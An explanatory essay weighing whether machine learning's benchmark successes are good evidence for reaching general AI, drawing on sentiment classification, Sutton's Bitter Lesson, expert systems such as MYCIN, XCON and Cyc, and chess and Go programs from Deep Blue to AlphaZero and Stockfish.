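# Is machine learning's success on AI benchmarks good evidence about which techniques will lead to general AI?

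## The argument from benchmarks to general AI, and how to weigh it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people need intelligence for, such as playing chess, translating a letter or diagnosing a fault. Since the 1950s researchers have taken two main approaches. In hand-coded AI, people write the system's knowledge, rules or evaluation formulas. In machine learning, people write a procedure that automatically adjusts the system using data or experience. Deep learning, the dominant form of machine learning since about 2012, uses neural networks with many layers of simple arithmetic units, and the procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and then usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. An agent is an AI system that carries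 out a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs.

The two approaches can be combined in a hybrid system, where both the learned parts and the hand-coded parts are essential. Search, in which a computer tries many possible moves, plans or proofs and keeps the best, can be used with either approach.

Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Machine learning has overtaken hand-coded AI on many of them. From this, many people make the extrapolation argument that machine learning will also lead to general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

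### One task, solved both ways

Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, wanted a program that could tell whether a film review was favourable. They took 1,400 reviews from an internet newsgroup, half positive and half negative, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the hand-coded version, they asked two graduate students in computer science to list words that indicate a reviewer's opinion. One student listed ten words, including "dazzling" and "unwatchable", and the other listed seventeen. A simple program then counted the positive and negative words in each review and classified it by the larger count. It was right 58% of the time with the shorter list and 64% with the longer one. With the shorter list, three in four reviews were ties, mostly because they contained none of the listed words.

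For the learned version, the researchers recorded which words each review contained, counting only the 16,165 words that appeared at least four times in the collection. They trained standard learning algorithms on two thirds of the reviews, labeled positive or negative, and tested them on the remaining third. The most accurate algorithm, a support vector machine, gives each word a weight, choosing the weights that separate positive from negative reviews by the widest possible margin. It was right 82.9% of the time, averaged over three such splits.

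The researchers also tried a compromise. They looked briefly at word counts in the whole collection, including the test reviews, and then drew up a list of fourteen items by hand, which reached 69%. Few people would have thought of two of the items without looking at the data. A question mark, as in "What was the director thinking?", counted against the film, and the word "still" counted in its favour.

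The comparison was a little unfair. A list of ten or seventeen words is a weak example of hand-coded AI, and a determined team would surely have beaten 64%. The learned version also depended on people. Reviewers had supplied the right answers as star ratings, and the researchers had chosen to treat each review as a set of words. The researchers had also simplified the task by leaving out neutral reviews and any review whose rating a program could not read. An industrial problem, meaning a task as a firm encounters it, has not been simplified in this way. It comes with unclear goals, poor data, rare cases and consequences for failure.

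### The extrapolation argument

The best-known case for expecting this pattern to repeat is a short essay. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, and by a large margin. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He makes four observations about the history of the field:

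- Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
- This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
- In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
- The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which puts growing amounts of computation into search and learning.

His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

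Four examples would be weak support by themselves, but Sutton also explains them by the falling price of compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, and its cost per unit has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to plan as though the compute available to them were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available, and the methods that can use it outperform the rest.

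Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, drew on the same history in 2016 and came to a much more modest conclusion. He considered "prosaic" general AI, a system that could replicate human behaviour without anyone having found a qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the probability that people would build one at more than 10%. One reason he gave was that, over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with lots of computation and data had done surprisingly well against approaches that require an understanding of how to think. Another was that he knew of no convincing argument that such a system could not be built. He did not need to predict that it would happen, because he was trying to persuade safety researchers to prepare for the possibility.

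Neither writer sets the argument out in steps. A fair reconstruction goes like this:

1. On many tasks that people have tried both ways, machine learning overtook hand-coded AI.
2. It did so for a general reason: compute keeps getting cheaper, and learning turns extra compute into better results while hand-written knowledge does not.
3. The same reason will go on operating on the tasks that machine learning has not yet won.
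4. General AI consists of tasks of this sort, with nothing left over that learning cannot supply.
5. So general AI, if people build it, will probably come from machine learning.

Premise 1 is a matter of history, and premise 2 is a plausible explanation of that history. Most of the difficulty is in premises 3 and 4. Nguyen (2026) gives a reason for caution about premise 3 in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Deep learning has dependable regularities, such as the tendency of more compute to improve performance, but they usually hold only in settings close to the ones where researchers found them. Physicists can apply what they learn about gravity on Earth to the Moon. Deep learning has few theories that anyone can trust in such different settings, and general AI may be very different from the settings researchers have studied.

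The economist Robin Hanson has challenged the whole argument by arguing that benchmarks are unusually tidy. Hand-written software and simple statistical methods long remained competitive on the messy problems of industry, which may resemble the work of a general AI more closely than any benchmark does.

Machine learning's record may understate what it can do, because it has had enough compute and know-how for only a short time. If so, its early defeats deserve little weight.

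### Three claims of different strength

People who cite the record often slide between three claims:

- **The single-task claim:** learning beats hand-coding on this task.
- **The most-tasks claim:** learning will beat hand-coding on most tasks.
- **The general-AI claim:** learning will reach general AI.

The single-task and most-tasks claims are comparisons between methods, while the general-AI claim is about reaching a certain level. A method can win every comparison without reaching that level if its competitors are poor. On the film reviews, for example, 82.9% accuracy against 64% was a large win. Yet Pang and colleagues thought the task relatively easy for people, noted that the same algorithms had reached 90% or more when sorting documents by topic, and presented their result as a sign of how hard the problem still was.

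The level is also demanding. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the level for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes to measure it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this standard requires parity across the whole profile of abilities, so strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. The systems that researchers scored in 2025 did not meet the standard. They were highly proficient in areas that depend on knowledge, but more benchmark wins there would not have made up for their critical deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories.

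The conclusion in step 5 is weaker than the general-AI claim because it includes the condition "if people build it". The conclusion is only that learning is the most likely route to general AI, not that learning will get there. This is a comparison between methods, so a record of comparisons is the right kind of evidence for it. But the record compares learning only with hand-coding, and other rivals are conceivable, including methods that do not exist yet and so cannot be tested on a benchmark.

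### The monkey and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onward, objected to the general-AI claim in particular. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revives his objection as the first of four fallacies she finds in predictions about AI. The fallacy is to suppose that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any improvement in any program counts as progress towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

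The comparison works because the monkey really does get higher, but its height doesn't show that climbing trees can lead to the moon. People did eventually reach the moon, by a different method. So the objection is compatible with general AI arriving. It concerns whether the techniques that are succeeding now will be the ones that produce it, and Mitchell gives examples of premature confidence on that point. Commentators hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM described Watson, its question-answering system, as a first step into a new era of computing.

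Mitchell gives two further reasons why benchmark wins look more impressive than they should. First, people judge a task's difficulty by how hard they find it, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Researchers at Google DeepMind called Go one of the most challenging of domains, but the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which children play, would have been far harder for a computer. Second, the names of benchmarks are misleading. By 2021 machines had beaten the measured human score on benchmarks with "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" in their titles, but Mitchell argues that these benchmarks test only narrow versions of those abilities. Many of them also let a system succeed by a shortcut, a statistical quirk of the test data that happens to correlate with the right answer.

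Defenders of the extrapolation argument have some good answers to Dreyfus. He was writing about the hand-coded programs of the 1960s, and he stressed common sense as the obstacle, meaning the unspoken background knowledge that people bring to ordinary language and loosely defined situations. Learned systems have since made much progress with ordinary language. Nguyen describes systems that can solve research-level problems in mathematics and speak hundreds of languages, but still make mistakes in trivial arithmetic. Their abilities are strangely uneven, but they extend well beyond one narrow task.

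Success with the same technique across a broad range of benchmarks supports the most-tasks claim more than it supports the general-AI claim. If an animal had used the same grip to climb trees, cliffs and drainpipes, an observer would have more reason to expect the grip to work on the next wall, but still no reason to expect the animal to reach the moon.

Finally, the example of the monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon shows that progress does not prove a method will reach its goal, but progress may still be evidence that it will. The monkey's climb is no evidence that climbing leads to the moon, because monkeys would climb trees just as often whether or not it did. Machine learning's successes are worthless as evidence in the same way only if they would have been just as likely had machine learning been a dead end. Whether this is true depends on the particular success.

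### What exactly is the trend a trend in?

Even if the trend deserves extrapolating, a forecaster still has to say what it is a trend in. The same history can be described as the success of language models, deep learning, learning in general, or whatever methods use more compute.

Sutton's own description in 2019 was the widest of these. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He had to include search because learning played no big part in one of his examples, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. That example is therefore not evidence for learning alone. Some readers have gone further and turned the essay into the slogan "scale is all you need". *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) accepts that scale is essential but argues that it is not sufficient to explain recent progress or to show how to make more.

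Sutton doubts that large language models are the leading example of his lesson, though many people now take them to be. Speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that language models use massive computation, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since their training data were written by people. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, just as the bitter lesson says earlier methods built on human knowledge were overtaken. Patel replied that developers could start with a language model and then have it learn from experience. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge has always been possible but has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get locked into it. He has since co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's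 *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Sutton's answer to Patel is itself an extrapolation from a handful of cases. It is open to the same doubts as any other.

Jeff Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, interprets the trend differently, as a sequence that repeats across the field. Researchers first try to program a whole system by hand. When that proves too hard, they hand-code some components and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. With enough data and compute, they find that the algorithm can learn the entire system, and the fully learned version often performs better and adapts more easily to new tasks. Computer vision is his clearest example. Early programs were entirely hand-coded. In later hybrids, people designed detectors for edges and textures, and an algorithm learned how to combine them. From about 2012, neural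 networks learned the detectors too.

Clune then applies the sequence to machine learning itself. People still design the networks' architectures, the learning algorithms and the training environments by hand. If learned parts always replace hand-designed ones, they should replace these too. There were already signs of this when he wrote, as a search algorithm had designed the network with the best score on ImageNet, a standard benchmark in image recognition. He proposes "AI-generating algorithms" that would learn all three automatically. He offers Darwinian evolution as proof that the idea can work, since that simple process produced the human mind, though it took an unfathomable amount of computation. He thinks this path is more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but says he is highly uncertain.

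Clune thinks the trend that deep learning's admirers cite counts against deep learning as people practised it in 2019. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Clune's algorithms and Sutton's experience-driven agents are both forms of machine learning. If either Clune or Sutton is right, the wide conclusion that general AI will come from machine learning of some kind still holds, but the narrow conclusion that it will come from the methods now in use fails. Christiano's prosaic AI needs something close to the narrow conclusion, since it assumes that nobody finds a new idea.

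A broad description of what has worked covers more successes but predicts less. "Whatever uses more compute", for example, has the longest list of wins but helps least in choosing between techniques.

### How much is a win worth?

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the prior odds of the first hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds. The figures in the example below are illustrative, not measured.

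Suppose machine learning has a 0.8 chance of winning on a given task if it is the route to general AI, and a 0.4 chance if general AI needs something else. A win then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2, so it doubles the odds that machine learning is the route. Five independent wins multiply those odds by 2⁵ = 32. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 4 (20%) ends at 8 to 1 (about 89%).

Now suppose the five wins have a single cause, so that if one happened, the other four had to happen too. Then they count as one win and multiply the odds by 2, and the same person ends at 1 to 2, or 33%.

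Real wins fall between these extremes, and for recent language models they look closer to the second. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI reports that a single underlying dimension approximates scores on 39 benchmarks well.

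Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds the same thing using the methods psychologists apply to intelligence tests. On five benchmarks, one common factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models, compared with 40–60% typically for people. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning appeared. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so the fall is suggestive at best.

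A model that tops five benchmarks on the day of its release has therefore not supplied five separate pieces of evidence. But the correlation also gives the extrapolation argument some support. If one improvement raises scores on law, coding and mathematics together, that suggests different kinds of intellectual work draw on something in common, as premise 4 claims. Krakauer lists less exciting explanations: the models train on overlapping text from the internet, and later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything.

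Wins decades apart in chess, speech and vision are more independent than this, but not fully independent. Sutton attributes them all to cheaper compute, and the better that explanation is, the less evidence each further example adds.

Losses also count as evidence. With the same figures, machine learning has a 0.2 chance of losing if it is the route to general AI and a 0.6 chance if it is not, so each loss divides the odds by 3. Five independent wins and two independent losses multiply the odds by 32/9, or about 3.6. Leaving out the two losses would overstate the evidence ninefold. If someone compiles a list by looking for wins, it is certain to contain wins under either hypothesis, so it isn't evidence for either one.

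A less obvious kind of selection is that researchers choose benchmark tasks partly because they are easy to score. Pang and colleagues say they chose film reviews for convenience, since the star ratings saved them from labelling anything by hand. Ease of scoring affects which method wins, because a learning algorithm needs a score to adjust itself towards, so a task that is easy to score is also easy to train on. Sutton himself now makes a related point. *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (The Decoder, 2026) reports his view that discovery requires some way of evaluating what a system produces. His examples of AI that makes real discoveries all have one: a game has a winner, a checker can verify a proof, and a program passes or fails its tests.

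To see the effect on the ratio, suppose that half of all tasks are easy to score and half are hard, and split the earlier figures accordingly:

| Kind of task | Chance of a win if learning is the route | Chance of a win if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Hard to score | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Average of the two | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |

The averages are still 0.8 and 0.4. But five independent wins on easily scored tasks now multiply the odds by only 3.5, compared with 32 for five wins on tasks drawn at random. If the five wins count as only one, the figure drops to 1.3. A single win on a task that is hard to score multiplies the odds by 7, twice as much as all five easily scored wins together.

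All of this depends on the 0.7 and the 0.1 in the third column. Someone who thinks easily scored tasks are a fair sample of intellectual work would replace both with 0.4, put 0.8 throughout the second column, and get 32 again. According to The Decoder, it is an open question how far the successes can extend beyond games, programming and other clearly testable tasks. We can find out by looking at how machine learning has done on work that nobody chose for being easy to score.

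## Expert systems and Cyc: hand-coded AI when it was winning

In the mid-1980s, anyone who expected the leading AI technique to go on to produce general AI would have chosen hand-coding. One program built from written rules had performed comparably to medical specialists in a blinded test, and another was saving a large computer company money, while learning systems had achieved little. So far, the expectation that hand-coding would lead to general AI has been wrong.

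The leading approach to AI had changed before. AI100, a long-running study of the field based at Stanford University, describes a swing between general methods and specialised, hand-coded knowledge in *Does it appear "building in how we think" works as an engineering strategy?* (2021). In the 1960s and 1970s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell tried to build general-purpose problem solvers, but in the 1980s programs full of hand-coded knowledge easily surpassed them. The field swung back to general methods in the 2010s, when large data sets and faster processors let deep learning outperform hand-tuned methods.

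### How an expert system works

The most successful AI programs of the 1980s were expert systems. An expert system's knowledge base holds what specialists know about one subject, mostly as if-then rules, and its inference engine, a general program, applies those rules to a case. Knowledge engineers interview the specialists and write the rules.

MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, is the classic example. Here are two invented rules in its style, much simplified:

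- IF the patient has meningitis and the headache began at least a week before admission, THEN there is some evidence that the cause is tuberculosis.
- IF there is evidence that the cause is tuberculosis, THEN the treatment should include a drug that works against tuberculosis.

MYCIN reasoned backwards from its goal. To choose a treatment, the engine looks for rules that end in a treatment and finds the second one. That rule depends on whether there is evidence of tuberculosis, so the engine looks for a rule that could settle this and finds the first. No rule can determine how long the headache has lasted, so the program asks the physician. If the answer is nine days, the first rule applies, and then so does the second. Real rules also included a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion, and the engine combined these numbers when several rules concerned the same disease.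 If asked to justify its advice, the program could list the rules it had used.

This kind of reasoning is shallow by design. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) noted that programs that reasoned in small steps from basic facts were usually too slow for real applications. Practical programs relied mostly on ready-made tactics.

### MYCIN against the physicians

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, before anyone had identified the organism responsible. They gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians (five of them faculty specialists in infectious disease) and a medical student. Eight outside specialists then rated their prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who had prescribed what or that one of the prescribers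 was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better | Cases accepted by at least five of the eight raters | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 42.5% | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

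The average for the five faculty specialists was 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by two favourable ratings out of 80, on only ten cases, so the study shows that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, not better. Its thoroughness mattered in a case of tuberculous meningitis, where a week of headache and other symptoms was a subtle clue. Five of the nine human prescriptions for that case included nothing that would have worked. Yu and colleagues point out that once someone has entered a rare disease into a program, it stays there.

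The test was closer to a benchmark than to hospital work, because someone else had already examined the patients and decided what to write down. The researchers left open whether practising physicians would accept MYCIN, and it never went into routine use.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

XCON, originally called R1, did go into routine use. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers order computers built from a wide choice of parts, and a typical system had about 90 components. Some orders combined incompatible parts, and others left out essential ones. Technical editors checked every order by hand, which held up production. According to *R1 and Beyond* (Polit, 1984), many attempts to automate the job had failed before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University tried an expert system.

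McDermott's team delivered the program in 1980 with about 750 rules. It had 2,500 rules by the time Polit, a DEC employee, described it, and it was configuring every VAX-11 computer that DEC made in the United States. According to a later history, the program saved $40 million a year.

The rules needed a lot of maintenance, which Polit thought was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's own engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over the program. The company later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people to do this kind of work. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. Wright (1993) calls this upkeep the system's most serious drawback. The rules changed so often because of DEC's business. The company estimated that 40–50% of the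 product knowledge in them changed each year. DEC eventually designed a new rule language and began rewriting XCON in it, mainly to make changes easier.

Other firms followed DEC. Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped to found the field, collected their successes in *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), which has sections on IBM, American Express, Toyota and Du Pont. A year earlier, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, had described their own program as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to enter operation. Both accounts could be accurate if most projects never got past a prototype, since books rarely cover prototypes that firms abandon.

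### Why expert systems stalled

Getting knowledge out of people and into rules was slow, even when the knowledge was simple. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, describe trying to encode an encyclopedia article about grebes, a family of water birds. The article said that grebes have small wings. The researchers found six possible meanings, including small next to a metre stick, small for a water bird and small next to the rest of the grebe, and each needed its own kind of entry. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are smaller in proportion to its body than a typical water bird's.

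The finished systems were also brittle, failing badly on anything their builders had not foreseen. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper by developers of Cyc, discusses a program whose rules about skin diseases are useless on any other subject. A program like this could diagnose a rusty car with measles if told about its reddish spots, because nobody had thought to write a rule saying that cars don't catch diseases.

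Adding rules made both problems harder to manage, because each new rule could interfere with old ones. Lenat (1995) describes in *CYC* how builders adjusted the fourth or fifth decimal place of a rule's strength so that it would barely override another rule. He thought this unworkable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat launched the Cyc project in 1984, at a research consortium of American computer companies, to write down common sense. Lenat and colleagues argued that people fall back on general knowledge and on analogies with other subjects when their specialised knowledge runs out, so a program with enough general knowledge would not be brittle. They argued that it would also be easier to extend, because a new fact could often start as an edited copy of a similar old one.

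Lenat and his colleagues had considered and rejected machine learning. Lenat had earlier written a program that started from about 115 mathematical concepts and rediscovered prime numbers, but it soon stopped finding anything interesting. Decades of such work had convinced them that learning would not scale up without a large base of knowledge to start from. The plan was for people to enter that base by hand until, after about ten years, Cyc knew enough to learn the rest by reading.

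Lenat reports that by 1995, a hundred person-years of work had produced about a million hand-written assertions, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Each assertion holds by default and within a stated context, because even "you can't see people's hearts" is false during heart surgery. Lenat dismissed automatic learning as a "free lunch". He argued that a reader needs to know the sizes of pens and boxes to understand "the box is in the pen", and that word statistics would not supply that knowledge.

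Lenat repeatedly revised his forecasts for Cyc. In 1990 he expected it to be ready to learn by 1995. In 1995 he had very high hopes for the next ten years. In 2001 he predicted that it would have 100 million assertions by 2007, which he thought was about the number of things a typical person knows. By 2016 he considered Cyc more or less done and turned to selling it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one use at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type a query to find patients for clinical studies and see the reasoning behind each match. This was useful, but expert systems had always done this sort of thing, and Cyc had needed new entries about medicine to do it.

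In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu (2025) puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The totals also suggest that Cyc never started to learn by itself on any large scale. If it had, as planned, the average number of assertions per person-year over the whole project should be many times the rate up to 1995. The average is about 15,000, and the rate up to 1995, when staff wrote the assertions, was about 10,000. The comparison is rough, since much of the staff's time went on software and customers' projects.

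Lenat eventually judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT often understood language better than Cyc did. They had learned this from text, without the foundation of hand-coded knowledge he had thought essential.

### The disagreement of 2008

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, were both well informed but still disagreed about Cyc in 2008, 24 years into the project. Their argument was part of a longer debate, and the review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* checks their predictions. Hanson thought Cyc was promising because its knowledge base was large and well integrated. He expected that people running serious AI projects would want to import it if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed.

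Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed testing a program by replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play exactly as before. He said Cyc might still grasp the number four, but the rest was "bogus", because the meaning of a word like "engineer" was in the minds of the people reading the screen.

The renaming test is less decisive than it sounds. Cyc would draw the same inferences after the renaming, and thousands of linked facts about a symbol narrow down what it could stand for. Hanson could have replied that Cyc only needed more facts. By 2011, though, he had partly conceded, saying that Cyc might have too little information or have it in the wrong format. According to the review, Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc.

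Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but that did not mean he knew what would work instead. He expected progress to depend far more on better algorithms than on compute, and guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer. Hanson gave more weight to hardware and, according to the review, was the better forecaster on that point.

### What the evidence supported in 1985

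A careful observer in 1985 could reasonably have accepted the single-task claim for hand-coding, at least for configuring computers, and the most-tasks claim if it covered only narrow jobs that a specialist could explain. The general-AI claim had almost no support. Configuring a VAX takes a few thousand facts about VAXes, so XCON would probably have succeeded whether or not written rules could ever produce general intelligence. Its success therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the general-AI claim.

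Warnings about expert systems were already in print. Lenat and colleagues opened their 1985 paper with a passage from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who said that hardly any expert systems had common sense. Polit had described the burden of maintaining them. An observer could have agreed with Lenat about the problem and still doubted that Cyc would solve it, because Cyc needed enormous amounts of the labour that expert systems were already short of.

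However, nobody could have predicted from the results of the time that neural networks would win. Most contests were between hand-coded knowledge and hand-coded general search, and neural networks of today's size were far beyond the computers available. The sensible conclusion in 1985 was that the route to general AI was unknown. Today's benchmark results could also be missing a technique that will later win.

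### Is machine learning's lead different?

Some people draw the stronger lesson that the leading technique always gets overtaken, so deep learning will be too. Hanson's claim that each AI boom looks like the last is similar. But the leading technique has changed only twice, which is very little to generalize from. In 2021, AI100 called the growth in the size of language models unsupportable and suggested that deep learning's dominance might be ending, but deep learning is still dominant five years later.

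The clearest difference from the 1980s is how systems improve. XCON and Cyc got better when people wrote more rules, and people do not get cheaper. Cyc's output per person-year rose by perhaps half in three decades, far less than compute per dollar did. Progress from hand-coding was therefore likely to level off, as Sutton describes, while progress from deep learning so far has not.

Breadth is a weaker argument than it seems, because Feigenbaum could also point to one technique working in banks, car factories and chemical plants. But only the inference engine was general. Each firm had to write its own rules, and rules for approving credit didn't help anyone build cars. Advances in deep learning carry over much better from one task to another. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that a real improvement to the transformer, the standard neural network design, would help with speech, text and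 images.

AI still takes human labour. AI100 quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who replied to Sutton that AI's notable successes all took a great deal of human ingenuity. But people no longer have to foresee each situation and write a rule for it, which Cyc's developers never finished doing.

XCON also bears on Hanson's view that industrial problems are better evidence than benchmarks. It handled real orders for a changing range of products, where mistakes cost money, and it succeeded where earlier attempts at automation had failed. Yet its success was no better a guide to general AI than MYCIN's results on ten written cases, because a firm will pay for a program that does one job well enough, and DEC could hire people to make up for what the program lacked. Industrial success can therefore mislead as badly as a benchmark score. The useful evidence from DEC was the cost of keeping XCON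 up to date, which a one-off test like MYCIN's could not have measured.

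## Chess, Go and NetHack

Expert systems had little competition from learning in the 1980s, but chess shows how a task can pass from hand-written knowledge to learning. Hand-written chess knowledge helped a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and learned judgement overtook it about twenty years later. The change is incomplete, because people still write the search inside the strongest chess program. In NetHack, a computer game from 1987, hand-coded programs by contrast easily beat learned ones in a 2021 contest, and no program has come near to winning the current version.

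### Deep Blue

A conventional chess program has two main parts. An evaluation formula scores how good a position looks. A search works through moves, replies and replies to those replies, and applies the formula where each line stops. The standard method, alpha-beta search, saves time by abandoning a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already examined. For example, suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. If it tries another move and the first reply it examines wins the program's queen, it can skip all the other replies to that move.

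IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. Its 480 special-purpose chips examined 100 to 200 million positions a second, enough to look about twelve half-moves ahead in every line and much further in forcing ones. Its formula for evaluating positions had about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file, and engineers set most of the weights by hand.

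Deep Blue's victory was a success for search rather than learning. It was not much of a success for hand-written knowledge either, because programmers had been writing down chess knowledge for decades and its distinctive advantage was speed. In 1997, anyone comparing learning with hand-coding would have had to count chess as a loss for learning, because no program with a learned evaluation was near the top.

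### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Deep Blue's approach failed at Go. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, but the worse problem was that nobody could write a good formula for evaluating positions. All the stones are alike, and the value of each depends on the pattern around it.

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned how to evaluate Go positions. One network learned from about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. A second network learned to predict the winner from a given position. AlphaGo's search used the predicted moves to choose which moves to explore, and the predicted winner to help evaluate the resulting positions. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

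AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, did without the human games. It started with the rules and a network whose connections had random strengths, and then repeated this cycle:

1. The network takes a position and produces a probability *p* for each legal move, along with a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search explores the position a few hundred times. At each branch it follows the move with the highest value of *Q* + *c* · *p* · √*N* / (1 + *n*). Here *Q* is the average forecast found beyond that move so far, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is how often the search has visited the position, and *c* is a constant. The search therefore tries moves with a high *p* early and neglects those that keep turning out badly.
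3. The program plays a move, favouring those the search tried most often, and continues until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that *p* moves closer to the share of tries each move received, and *v* moves closer to the actual result.

The cycle works because looking ahead usually produces a better move than the network's initial choice, so the network can keep learning from the search. A better network then makes the next search better. The opponent is also always as strong as the learner, so even a beginner wins about half its games and gets a useful training signal from them.

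AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, after about four hours of training, although about 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated games during that time. In the first published match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't spend longer on critical moves. Stockfish also had too little memory for its number of processors, and the version was a year old. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a longer match with normal time limits and more memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

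The Elo rating scale makes the two results comparable. A lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a draw counts as half a win. AlphaZero's 64% in the first match is a lead of 100 points, and its 57% in the second is a lead of about 52. So the critics were right that the conditions mattered, but AlphaZero was still ahead after DeepMind changed them. One complaint can't be resolved, because the two programs ran on different kinds of processor and there is no agreed way to equate them. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, so it won by judging positions better.

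### Stockfish replaces its evaluation

Stockfish's developers then adopted a learned evaluation themselves, announcing it in *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* in August 2020. An NNUE, or efficiently updatable neural network, is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and the program recalculates only part of it after a typical move. Programmers had first used the idea for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

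For a while Stockfish could run with either its hand-written evaluation or a learned one, using the same alpha-beta search, which allowed an unusually clean comparison. In 60,000 fast games between the two, the learned evaluation won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo points. In 40,000 slower games on more processors, it led by 89. It led even though using the network halved the number of positions Stockfish examined per second, as Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

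Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the first full release with the network was about 130 Elo points stronger than its predecessor. The gap between the network and the hand-written evaluation kept growing. *SF wiki exploration* quotes Stockfish's own documentation, which puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 points behind by the time the developers deleted it in the summer of 2023. With that gap, it would be expected to score 19% against the network. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without it, was up to 27 points stronger than the previous version, though it also had improved networks.

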